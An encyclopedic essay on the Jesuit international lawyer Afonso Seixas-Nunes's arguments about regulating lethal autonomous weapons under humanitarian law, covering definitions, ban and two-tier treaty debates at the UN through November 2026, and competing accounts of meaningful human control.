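# Afonso Seixas-Nunes on regulating lethal autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

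## The author, the weapons and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is, roughly, a weapon that finds and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. States have been discussing whether and how to regulate these weapons since 2013, mostly at United Nations meetings in Geneva. Many governments and campaigners want a new treaty, and some want an outright ban. Another demand, often part of the treaty proposals, is that people keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Afonso Seixas-Nunes, a Jesuit priest and international lawyer, argues instead that the existing laws of war can govern AWS, provided that States answer for errors in the software and that courts can punish programmers who foresee a crime and go ahead anyway.

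Seixas-Nunes was born in Porto in 1973, studied law there, joined the Jesuits in 1998, took further degrees in philosophy and theology, and became a priest in 2010, according to Boston College Law School. They came to the subject of AWS through a master's thesis at the London School of Economics on American drone strikes in Pakistan. They then wrote a doctorate on AWS at the University of Essex, supervised by the international lawyer Noam Lubell and the philosopher Wayne Martin. They completed it in 2019, and Cambridge University Press published it as a book in 2022. By then they had spent time at the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict and moved to Saint Louis University. In 2026 they joined Boston College as a tenured associate professor, according to BC Law Magazine's *Faculty Expands*. Armed forces have taken an interest in the work. Israel invited Seixas-Nunes to its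 military lawyers' conference on the law of armed conflict in 2023, the Dutch defence ministry to an expert conference on AWS in 2024, and the Portuguese defence ministry in 2025.

### A weapon, not an agent

Seixas-Nunes (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Deploying States*, defines an autonomous weapon system (AWS) as one that people design and program for a mission, that can adapt, and that identifies, selects and engages (attacks) military targets "without human intervention".

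The words "weapon system" rule out the idea that an AWS is a new kind of actor in war. Some scholars have argued that a machine which picks its own targets blurs the line between a weapon and a combatant. Seixas-Nunes traces this idea to a confusion over the word "autonomy". Philosophers and lawyers use it for the self-government of a being that can answer for its acts, while engineers mean only that a system does its job without supervision. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and 'Autonomy'* (2022), the book's third chapter, Seixas-Nunes calls the shift from the engineers' sense to the philosophers' a "misappropriation of language". The legal scholar Tim McFarland, whom the 2022 article quotes, gives the everyday example of firewalls, many of which are autonomous in the technical sense because they pursue a preset goal without further instructions.

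Even specialists can easily assign people's legal duties to machines. Eric Talbot Jensen, who writes on the law of armed conflict, argued that military operators must ensure that an autonomous system "can exercise constant care". The law places the duty of constant care for civilians on people. Seixas-Nunes objects that Jensen's phrase transfers this duty to the machine, whereas the State itself remains obliged to field weapons that comply with the law. For the same reason, Seixas-Nunes rejects treating an AWS as a legal delegate under the maxim *qui facit per alium, facit per se* (whoever acts through another acts themselves).

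If an AWS is classified as a weapon, the existing law on weapons applies to it, including the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires before a State adopts a new weapon. The classification also means that blame for an unlawful attack must fall on a person or a State, because there is nobody else to blame. It does not settle which person or State is to blame, and most of Seixas-Nunes's later work addresses that question.

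The next element, that people design and program the system, is meant to exclude the self-determining machines of science fiction. Seixas-Nunes writes that military personnel will establish the design, the structure of the learning algorithm and even its "variables and weights", which leaves the machine no room for self-determination. This overstates human control over machine learning, where engineers choose the structure and the training data but the training process sets the weights. The legal point still holds because people decide to build, train and field the system, though they may not know in detail what they have built.

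Finally, the system is designed for a specific mission. Roboticists keep repeating that nobody will design these algorithms for general or uncertain purposes, and Seixas-Nunes complains that legal scholars often forget this. His 2022 book, *The Legality and Accountability of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides a mission's algorithm into one part that assesses the situation, one that makes the selection and one that manages the situation, each covering a stage of the targeting process. Within the limits of its mission, the system adapts. After an operator activates it, it gathers new data from the battlefield and uses them to select a target and determine when and how to attack.

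In *What happened to the Lubanga Case*, a July 2022 blog post, Seixas-Nunes repeats the definition almost word for word but ends it with "without human supervision". They give no reason for the change and may regard the two phrases as equivalent, but their meanings are not quite the same. A system that fires by itself while an officer watches a screen, ready to stop it, works without intervention most of the time but is always supervised, so whether it counts as an AWS depends on which version of the definition is used.

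Seixas-Nunes is also inconsistent about whether AWS exist. In the April article, he calls them "now a reality" and cites Turkish Kargu drones in Syria, an Israeli drone swarm in Gaza and Russian Kub-Bla drones in Ukraine. In the July blog post, he writes that AWS do not yet exist. The most likely explanation, which he does not state, is that he uses the term loosely in the article's opening pages and that none of those drones clearly meets the strict definition, which requires adaptive software.

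### Why the software is hard to foresee

Seixas-Nunes expects AWS to run on neural networks, and much of the legal argument depends on how these behave. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the output of the last layer is right often enough. The result is a set of statistical associations, which Seixas-Nunes describes as predictive and not causal: the network can assign a high probability to an object being a tank without understanding what a tank is for.

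On this account, nobody can tell in advance how the layers will process an input unlike earlier ones. It is also doubtful whether anyone can reconstruct afterwards why the network selected one target over another, because operators can observe the inputs and outputs but not the relations among the data in between, which is why such a network is commonly called a "black box". Seixas-Nunes also cites a 2022 paper by the mathematicians Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen, who describe instability as the "Achilles' heel" of modern AI. In an unstable method, a slight change in input can produce a large change in output.

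In *Introducing Autonomous Systems of War*, the book's first chapter, Seixas-Nunes (2022) names two military advantages of AWS: a "dissociation of risk", because soldiers no longer need to be where the danger is, and a "dissociation of communication", because the weapon no longer needs a link to its operator. The second advantage also removes the person who might have noticed a mistake.

The blog post's claim that neural networks are "unpredictable by definition" conflates opacity with unpredictability. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown how often they work. Testers can likewise measure how often a network misidentifies a vehicle. A narrower and stronger objection is that an error rate measured on a test range may not hold on a battlefield, where conditions shift and an enemy is trying to deceive the sensors. Seixas-Nunes also writes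 that a system can "learn" during its mission. Some can, but many networks keep their weights fixed after training, which makes them easier to test. These networks adapt only in the sense that they respond to new data.

This description of the technology comes from an article published in 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The article's examples of recent progress are speech recognition, object recognition and machine translation. In an interview for Meyerhoff (2026), *Law Professor Fr. Afonso Seixas-Nunes, SJ, Contemplates AI, War and Human Dignity*, Seixas-Nunes still described neural networks as inherently unreliable and insisted that algorithms optimise and do not decide.

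### The rules an attack must meet

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how parties may fight once a war has begun. It contains hundreds of rules, but most of the debate about AWS concerns three of them.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty of precautions in attack, in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, requires "constant care" to spare civilians and "all feasible precautions" in the choice of weapons and methods. It also obliges attackers to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States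 and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but customary law binds every State to the core of all three rules.

Some of these rules are harder for an AWS to follow than others. Trained networks do well at tasks such as recognising a type of armoured vehicle. They do not do well at weighing a dead bystander against a destroyed radar station, since the law supplies no common unit. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Seixas-Nunes discusses, explains the difficulty in terms of training data. A model needs precisely labelled examples, and legal language is deliberately vague, so nobody can produce a reliable set of images marked "proportionate" and "disproportionate". The rule on precautions includes a duty to call off an attack, which presupposes that someone can still do so after launch.

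Seixas-Nunes concedes in the book's introduction that it will be a "considerable challenge" for the champions of AWS to prove that the systems can comply. But Seixas-Nunes does not think the difficulty of meeting the rules shows that rules are missing. They rely on Rain Liivoja, a scholar of military law, who argues that IHL is largely technology-neutral because it regulates the conduct of people, whatever they fight with. The International Court of Justice similarly held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that humanitarian law applies to weapons of the future as well as those of the past.

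### The forum, and the quarrel over words

States have pursued the question mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons its members consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. In 2013 the member States asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The States then set up a more formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. It is open to all CCW members, as well as other States, international organisations and campaign groups.

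The GGE works by consensus, so a single government can block a conclusion that all the others accept. The group agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019 but then stalled. The 2020 round of talks, which continued until April 2021, ended without a substantive report. Later in 2021 the delegates could not agree even on how to record their discussions, so they settled for a summary by the chair. Seixas-Nunes notes with some exasperation that, after eight years of talks, the 2021 agenda still included the "characterization" of the weapons under discussion.

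The disagreement over what an AWS is has existed from the start. In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes as the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The glossary in *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) defines an AWS as any weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". It expressly includes systems that a person supervises and can override. The British Ministry of Defence set a far higher threshold. Its August 2017 doctrine reserved the term for machines that can "understand higher-level intent" and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight, as quoted in Tom Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the UK Parliament.

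A ship's gun may track incoming missiles and fire at them by fixed rules once a sailor has switched it on, while the sailor can still stop it at any moment. This gun is an AWS under the American definition. It is not one under the British definition, because it does not understand anyone's intent, and probably not under Seixas-Nunes's either, because fixed rules do not make a system adaptive. Delegates who bring these definitions to the talks can all speak of "autonomous weapons" and mean different machines, some in service for decades and others that may never be built.

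Seixas-Nunes gives the two documents great weight and writes in the book that they "initiated" the entire debate. This is not quite right, since the British text appeared four years after the CCW had taken up the subject. The British position was older, though. On Seixas-Nunes's reading, a 2011 doctrine note already treated AWS as "self-aware" systems. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) replaced that note. The book also shortens the definitions, to weapons that operate "without human intervention" for the Americans and "without human control" for the British. The shortened versions seem to differ by only one noun because they omit the British requirement for understanding, which sets that text apart.

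Seixas-Nunes regards the absence of a common definition as a main cause of the deadlock. The abstract of the 2019 Essex thesis, *The Legitimacy and Accountability for the Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists the "lack of a common ground for discussion" as one reason the dispute is so intense. The book's second chapter, *AWS* (2022), compares the definitions of Ireland, the Netherlands, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States and finds that they reflect different conceptions of AI and opposite approaches to accountability. If States cannot agree on what the person at the controls should be doing, they are unlikely to agree on a rule about it. Seixas-Nunes therefore works on a definition before making any argument about legality.

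The disagreement over definitions may also be a symptom of conflicting interests. Watts argues that the parties lack consensus because each has an interest in defining the terms to suit itself. The British case fits this well. The ministry acknowledged that its terms were tied to UK policy and to its interpretation of international law. Article 36, a British campaign group, pointed out in its commentary *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* that the government promised never to develop autonomous weapons while defining them so ambitiously that the promise excluded nothing anyone could build. On this reading, a shared vocabulary would expose the conflict of interests but not resolve it.

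Later events give some support to both readings. The UK has since withdrawn the 2017 doctrine, and the American directive of 2023 changed the old definition only by dropping the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) observed. In Geneva, a draft text of November 2024 recorded provisional rough consensus on several points, including a characterisation of the weapons. So the delegates could make progress on the definition after all, though their mandate still left open whether the result would be a treaty.

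## Calls for a ban and for a treaty, from Geneva to the General Assembly

The most direct way to govern AWS would be to ban them before armed forces depend on them. According to Seixas-Nunes, 30 States and 165 non-governmental organisations wanted a pre-emptive ban by early 2022. His examples include Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Iraq, New Zealand, Venezuela and the Holy See. Australia, France, Germany, India, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Spain, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed one, either because they were already developing autonomous technology or because they objected to regulating it in advance. China, which he does not mention, wanted to ban the use of the weapons but not their development.

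This count understates the support for new law at the time. In 2020 a majority of the CCW's member States already wanted a binding instrument to "prohibit or restrict" the weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*. That majority included governments that would accept rules short of a ban, and those governments have shaped most of what has happened since.

### The case for a ban

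In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked States to declare national moratoria until they had agreed on the future of AWS, as Seixas-Nunes recounts in the book. Campaigners went further and sought a preemptive ban. Goose (2014), who worked for Human Rights Watch, argued in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* that delegating life-or-death decisions to machines crosses a moral line and attacks human dignity. Goose also doubted that the weapons could comply with IHL and feared that they would spread.

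In its 2020 text, Human Rights Watch turned the argument from dignity into a proposed rule. Some weapons would attack people using a "target profile", a set of sensor data such as weight, heat or sound that the software treats as the mark of a category of person. The weapon fires when the data match. Human Rights Watch holds that this dehumanises violence, and warns that it could discriminate, because a programmer could build age, gender or race into the profile or a biased algorithm could have the same effect. The concern about dignity would apply equally to a weapon that made no mistakes and only ever hit enemy soldiers.

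The legal argument does depend on mistakes. Human Rights Watch compares AWS with antipersonnel landmines, which explode under whoever steps on them, so the soldier who laid them cannot direct them at combatants. The Mine Ban Treaty outlaws these mines but allows mines that a soldier sets off by remote control, because the soldier can choose the victim and the moment. In Human Rights Watch's view, a learning system with unpredictable effects resembles the mine that its victim sets off.

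The analogy with landmines is only partial, because a landmine cannot tell a soldier from a child, while an AWS carries sensors and software meant to do so, though these may work badly.

Campaigners also worry about accountability. If software that nobody fully understands attacks a school bus, a prosecutor must still prove that some person had a guilty mind. The legal scholar Thompson Chengeta, whom Seixas-Nunes quotes, thinks the unpredictability of AWS may make this an "unresolved challenge". Critics conclude that there would be a "responsibility gap", a class of unlawful killings for which nobody is held responsible. A ban would avoid the gap by keeping the weapons out of use.

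### How far Seixas-Nunes rejects a ban

Seixas-Nunes replies mainly to the argument about accountability. In the abstract of the thesis, Seixas-Nunes finds "no reasons to proclaim a 'responsibility gap'" and insists that IHL provides the tools to deal with AWS. Seixas-Nunes holds people responsible for unlawful harm caused by human fault, and the State responsible for unlawful harm caused by the system's own errors. Someone would then be responsible for every such violation. This may not satisfy campaigners who want to see individuals punished, because holding a State liable does not send anyone to prison.

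His position also implies that existing law already forbids the use of any AWS that cannot meet the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that there is no sound legal case for banning one that can.

The argument from dignity is harder to answer in this way, because IHL governs whom a party may attack and with what care. An enemy soldier is normally a lawful target whether a person or a program selects them. Seixas-Nunes seems to share part of the campaigners' premise. In the 2026 interview, Meyerhoff reports Seixas-Nunes's view that an algorithm cannot be "ethical", because ethics requires human understanding. Seixas-Nunes does not conclude from this that States should ban the weapons.

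Seixas-Nunes does not explicitly reject a ban in the thesis abstract, the book's introduction or the two pieces from 2022. According to its summary, the book's second chapter, *AWS*, examines the arguments on both sides, but the summary gives no verdict. It is still fairly safe to infer that he rejected a ban in those years, since someone who thinks the law already has the tools it needs has little reason to want one.

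The clearest statement of Seixas-Nunes's position dates from April 2026, when Meyerhoff paraphrased him as believing that the use of AWS is inevitable and that a ban is unrealistic, because countries that want the technology will disregard the law. This is a prediction about how States will behave, and it leaves open whether a ban would be desirable if States obeyed it. By contrast, the Holy See, which governs Seixas-Nunes's own church, wants a ban.

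A case cited in the 2022 article supports the same point on legal grounds. In *Nicaragua v United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that no rules limit a sovereign State's armaments except those the State has accepted. Seixas-Nunes uses the case to show that international law rests on consent, and does not turn it against a ban. But it follows that a State which stayed outside a ban treaty would not need to disregard the law to build AWS, since it would break no treaty obligation.

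Campaigners reply that a clear prohibition creates a stigma around a weapon, and Human Rights Watch argues that this can influence armed groups and governments that never joined the treaty. Its best precedent for acting early is the CCW's own 1995 protocol, in which States banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in war. The ban did not stop surgeons from using lasers to correct eyesight or armed forces from using them against equipment.

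Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers are a narrower class of weapon than AWS. They were probably also easier to give up. AWS could keep soldiers out of danger and process data faster than any human operator, and militaries will not readily give up either advantage.

Landmines are a harder test of the stigma argument. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and in 2025 five European States that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving it. Stigma may restrain governments much less when they fear an invasion than when they feel secure.

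The objection that a ban is unrealistic has some force, but it also creates a difficulty for Seixas-Nunes. His alternative relies on IHL, and a government that would ignore a ban might ignore IHL too. He seems to see the problem, since he closes the 2022 article by asking whether States will ever accept the change he wants to the International Criminal Court's statute.

### From a ban to two tiers

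By the time Seixas-Nunes published the count of 30 States, the campaign was no longer asking for a simple ban. The treaty that Human Rights Watch outlined in 2020 would cover every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. It would impose a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. It would also prohibit weapons that by their nature operate without such control and weapons that use target profiles to attack people. Other systems would remain lawful, subject to specific duties meant to keep them under control.

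Diplomats use the term "two-tier approach" for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Such a treaty would cover a ship's gun that uses sensors to select and shoot down incoming missiles, but unlike a total ban, it would let a navy keep the gun if the crew retained enough control.

The campaign's public language now reflects this design. In October 2025 Stop Killer Robots (2025), by then a coalition of more than 270 organisations in over 70 countries, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it wanted a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons. According to the coalition's *Statement on Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025), more than 120 States had affirmed the need for a new treaty by that year.

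The 120 governments calling for a treaty are four times the 30 that Seixas-Nunes's article counts as calling for a ban. A government that wants to keep some autonomous weapons could easily support such a treaty but not a ban, so part of the growth in support must come from the change in what campaigners were asking for.

### The General Assembly resolutions

Russia can block a decision in the CCW, which decides by consensus, but not in the General Assembly, which votes by majority. The Assembly also includes the roughly one third of UN members that have not joined the Convention, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind States.

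The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AWS, 78/241, on 22 December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. Resolution 79/62, adopted on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, called for open consultations in New York. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need*, representatives of 96 States attended these on 12 and 13 May 2025, along with international organisations, campaigners, academics and companies. The consultations were the first international meeting at the UN in New York devoted to autonomous weapons.

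The General Assembly adopted a third resolution, 80/57, on 1 December 2025. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, had approved the draft in November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025).

The text, published as the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), is more cautious than the vote might suggest. The Assembly only "noted" Secretary-General António Guterres's calls for a binding two-tier treaty. It warned of an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and weapons reaching armed groups, but also recognised that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances. Its main request was for the CCW's members to work towards completing a set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", which left the work in a forum where one State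 can block it.

Two passages in the resolution favour Seixas-Nunes's general position. The Assembly affirmed that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, and reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with it. GIGA (2026), a research brief from the German Institute for Global and Area Studies, disagrees, describing a "regulatory vacuum" in which no binding international law governs the use of AWS. Yet it also says that the use of AWS in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan contravenes two articles of Additional Protocol I, which would be impossible if no binding law applied. There is no treaty written specifically for these weapons, and States disagree about whether they need one.

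Support in the General Assembly has held up. When the committee voted again in October 2026, 163 States were in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

### The rolling text and the November 2026 mandate

In Geneva, meanwhile, the GGE had been working on a draft since 2024 under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. Delegates call it the "rolling text" because the chair revises it as the talks go on. It characterises the weapons and restates that IHL applies to them. It prohibits systems that nobody could use in accordance with IHL and lists measures for the rest, such as testing, legal review, training, and limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation. The draft thus has two tiers, though the prohibited tier is much narrower than the one Human Rights Watch proposed.

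In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 States that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft. These States made up a third of the CCW's 128 members, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025). Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a year later the talks produced an agreed text.

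The CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do next when it met in Geneva in November 2026. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that he urged delegates in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Seixas-Nunes had listed Brazil and New Zealand among the States that wanted a ban.

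Their proposal failed. After overnight bargaining that ended on 21 November, States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In the same report, activists accuse Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and advocacy groups put most of the blame on Russia.

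Attendees disagree about the value of this outcome. *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the conference's chair, Julien Thöni, described it as an agreement to start drafting an international instrument, and that nearly 100 countries had backed binding negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". ABC News also quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, objecting that States had settled for a fourteenth year of talks.

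The mandate is real progress because the GGE, after years of work on elements and definitions, now has a date by which to turn them into an instrument. States have not decided whether that instrument will be binding, and the consensus rule means Russia and the United States can block agreement in 2028, as they could in 2026. Campaigners have also seen earlier dates pass. Human Rights Watch had asked States to open negotiations by the end of 2021, and Guterres by 2026.

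Delay especially weakens the case for a pre-emptive rule. States banned blinding lasers when no army had anything to give up, but in November 2026 activists told reporters that drones able to strike independently had already been used in a few conflict zones, though not yet widely.

A researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argues in Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that the choice between a binding treaty and nothing is "more apparent than real". Governments are also considering political commitments and continued dialogue, and they differ over whether rules should cover human rights and security as well as humanitarian harm. Even a non-binding text might have some legal effect. If most States agreed on how to test an AWS before using it, a court could later consult that agreement when deciding which precautions were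 "feasible".

### Seixas-Nunes's objections and a two-tier treaty

Seixas-Nunes does not appear to have commented publicly on the General Assembly's resolutions, the two-tier approach, the rolling text or the November 2026 mandate. His reasons for doubting a ban, stated or implied, apply only partly to a two-tier treaty.

The claim that IHL already has the tools to regulate autonomous weapons is strongest as an objection to the rolling text's prohibition. If the law already forbids the use of weapons that cannot comply with it, a treaty forbidding the same weapons adds little beyond clarity. The claim is a weaker objection to Human Rights Watch's proposed ban on target profiles, which would outlaw some attacks that IHL permits.

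It is even weaker against the regulated tier, because Seixas-Nunes himself wants new duties, which a treaty could set out. In the book's introduction, he calls for a legal requirement that designers, programmers, technicians and commanders take on a higher level of responsibility. In the 2022 blog post, he writes that the traditional framework of accountability "requires further reflection" for AWS.

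The prediction that States will disregard a ban should also be less convincing for a treaty that lets them keep most of their weapons. A military power could join, accept testing requirements and limits on use, and still field AWS. The events of November 2026 cast some doubt on this. If the activists are right, the United States and Russia blocked stronger language even though the proposal was no longer a total ban. The outcome in Geneva fits either of two explanations: they may object to any legal commitment in this area, or fear that negotiations would end in broad prohibitions.

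A two-tier treaty makes the problems of definition worse. Like a total ban, it must distinguish AWS from everything else, but it must also distinguish the AWS that States have to give up from those they may keep. The rough consensus on a characterisation helps only with the first distinction.

Where the inner boundary falls would matter a great deal to Seixas-Nunes. Human Rights Watch would prohibit complex systems whose machine-learning algorithms produce "unpredictable or inexplicable effects", and Seixas-Nunes describes the neural networks inside AWS in much the same terms. If his description is right, Human Rights Watch's treaty would ban nearly every weapon he has in mind. Under the rolling text, the same weapons would stay lawful unless nobody could use them in compliance with IHL.

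## Meaningful human control

In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36, named after the rule on weapons reviews, began publishing papers arguing that international law should require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The papers brought the phrase into use, and the treaty that Human Rights Watch outlined in 2020 depends on it.

States accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" more readily than a ban. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), offer several reasons. Anyone can understand the phrase without knowing how a weapon works, and it is vague enough for governments that disagree to endorse it together. It also lets delegates set aside the question of where automation ends and autonomy begins, and ask instead how much control people should keep over any weapon. A government could probably also support it without committing to give anything up.

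Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, called the requirement of meaningful human control "little more than an empty box" because even its supporters did not agree on what would make control meaningful. In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to ensure such control over the selection and attack of targets. Several military powers, including the United States, opposed such a treaty.

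### Where the person stands

Lawyers and engineers usually describe control by a person's place in the "loop" that runs from finding a target to firing at it. A person in the loop chooses the target, or approves the software's choice, before the weapon fires. A person on the loop watches the weapon choose targets and fire by itself, and can stop it. In a third arrangement, people exercise control only before launch. Engineers decide what the software may treat as a target, and a commander sets the area and duration of the mission. The Dutch government has called its version of this the "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack.

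None of these arrangements guarantees much by itself. An operator in the loop needs a working link to the weapon, and may out of habit approve whatever the software suggests, which psychologists call automation bias. An operator on the loop needs time to react. Singapore's delegate argued at the GGE's final session that when missiles are seconds away, a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully in an air defence system, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript.

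Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that control at the planning stage can work for a target that commanders have already located, such as a bunker on a map. They think it fails for a weapon that circles an area for hours looking for something to attack, because civilians may arrive after the commander has made the only human decision.

### Three statements by Seixas-Nunes

Seixas-Nunes does not say in his 2022 article, the blog post or the book's chapter summaries whether he would support a legal requirement of meaningful human control. He made three relevant statements in 2022, which are hard to reconcile.

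According to the summary of its fifth chapter, *Accountability and Liability for the Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Seixas-Nunes, 2022) holds that what matters in law is whether human operators or autonomous weapon systems better guarantee compliance with international humanitarian law. On this test, human control is only a means to compliance. If software could tell soldiers from civilians more reliably than a frightened gunner, there would be no independent legal reason to require a human gunner.

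This view has some merit. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, even though humans were firmly in control. The ship's computers had recorded the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

But the test is hard to apply, particularly for someone who considers neural networks unpredictable. A State can compare error rates on a test range, but IHL applies to each attack separately. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that learned systems make strange and potentially catastrophic mistakes that a human operator would easily avoid. Such a system might do better than soldiers on average and still be the wrong choice in a street full of civilians.

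The wording of the test is also hard to reconcile with Seixas-Nunes's insistence that an AWS is a weapon and that legal duties fall on people. The test fits his position best if it means that commanders and States should use whichever arrangement, with or without an operator, will lead to fewer violations.

The second statement is in the July 2022 blog post, where Seixas-Nunes finds it "highly questionable" that an operator could exercise any type of control after activating an AWS. His reasons are the opacity of the software and the amount and speed of the data it would process. If he is right, a supervisor with a stop button provides little protection.

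In the 2022 article, written three months earlier, he seems to say the opposite. He calls the GGE's eleven guiding principles of 2019 a "note of optimism", quotes three of them, and concludes that under these principles "humans will be present (in or on the loop)" throughout the decision-making process. He repeats the point later in the article.

The principles do not go that far. The one Seixas-Nunes relies on says that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because people cannot transfer accountability to machines, and that States should consider this across the weapon's entire life cycle. But a person can be responsible for an attack without being present. An officer who orders an artillery barrage, for example, is responsible for where the shells land, though nobody can call them back. The reference to the life cycle covers design and testing,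 but it does not require an operator to be present during an attack. Another of the eleven principles says that interaction between people and machines may take various forms and happen at various stages of the life cycle. It leaves open which form and which stage, which Seixas-Nunes treats as settled.

His reading also conflicts with his definition of an AWS, which excludes human intervention. A weapon with a person in the loop does not meet that definition because someone must approve each attack. A weapon with a person on the loop can meet only the version of the definition that allows supervision.

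If the principles require a person in or on the loop, and no person can control an AWS once it is running, then no AWS can satisfy the principles. Taken literally, the statements would therefore be an argument for keeping the weapons out of service, a conclusion he does not want to reach.

### Control through the mission

On a more charitable reading, the "decision-making process" in the article may begin long before the battle. Just after the remark about the loop, Seixas-Nunes says that people should measure risk at every level of the development cycle. Later he gives designers and programmers the job of encoding the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and how forces may fight. Since he also holds that people will program every AWS for a specific mission, they arguably control the attack by setting its terms in advance.

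This would remove the contradiction, but it would use "in or on the loop" in an unusual sense. It also has respectable legal support. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for IHL, told the GGE's final session that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. The United Nations records the ICRC's view that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them.

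Suppose a commander sends an AWS to destroy tanks in an empty stretch of desert during the next half hour. The commander knows roughly what it will find there, and few civilians are at risk even if the software confuses one vehicle with another. If the same AWS operates over a city for two days, buses and ambulances come and go, crews may abandon their tanks and surrender, and the commander's original judgement becomes less relevant over time. The programming is identical in both cases, but the commander has much control over the effects only in the desert.

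Programming for a mission resolves the tension when the mission is narrow. Seixas-Nunes says missions will be "well-defined and specific", but he doesn't specify in either the article or the blog post how long a mission may last or how large an area it may cover. Adaptation is a further difficulty because the more an AWS adapts, the less its programmers can anticipate what it will do.

The knowledge needed for control is also divided between the programmer, who may understand the software, and the commander, who understands the village. Seixas-Nunes thinks it unrealistic to expect commanders to understand neural networks, and expects them to depend on designers and programmers. This is one reason he wants programmers to share criminal liability, but sharing liability does not give either person the knowledge they lack.

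Mission programming also cannot fulfil a commander's duty to call off an attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. A commander who expects to lose contact with the weapon can at most refuse to use it where circumstances are likely to change.

### A level of control for each task

Amoroso and Tamburrini think it is a mistake to look for one standard of control that suits every weapon. A standard strict enough to prohibit a drone that hunts people in a town would also ban missile defences that hardly anyone objects to. They therefore vary the requirement, using five levels adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

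| Level | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not select targets | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which one to attack |
| 3 | Selects a target | Approves it before the attack |
| 4 | Selects and attacks targets | Supervises, and can override or abort |
| 5 | Selects and attacks targets | Sets the mission, then takes no further part |

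Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could allow a lower level of control only by agreeing internationally on an exception, which Amoroso and Tamburrini call a "bridge rule". The "if" part of each rule describes what the weapon is for, what it attacks, where it operates, and how its software and sensors work, and the "then" part gives the level of control required.

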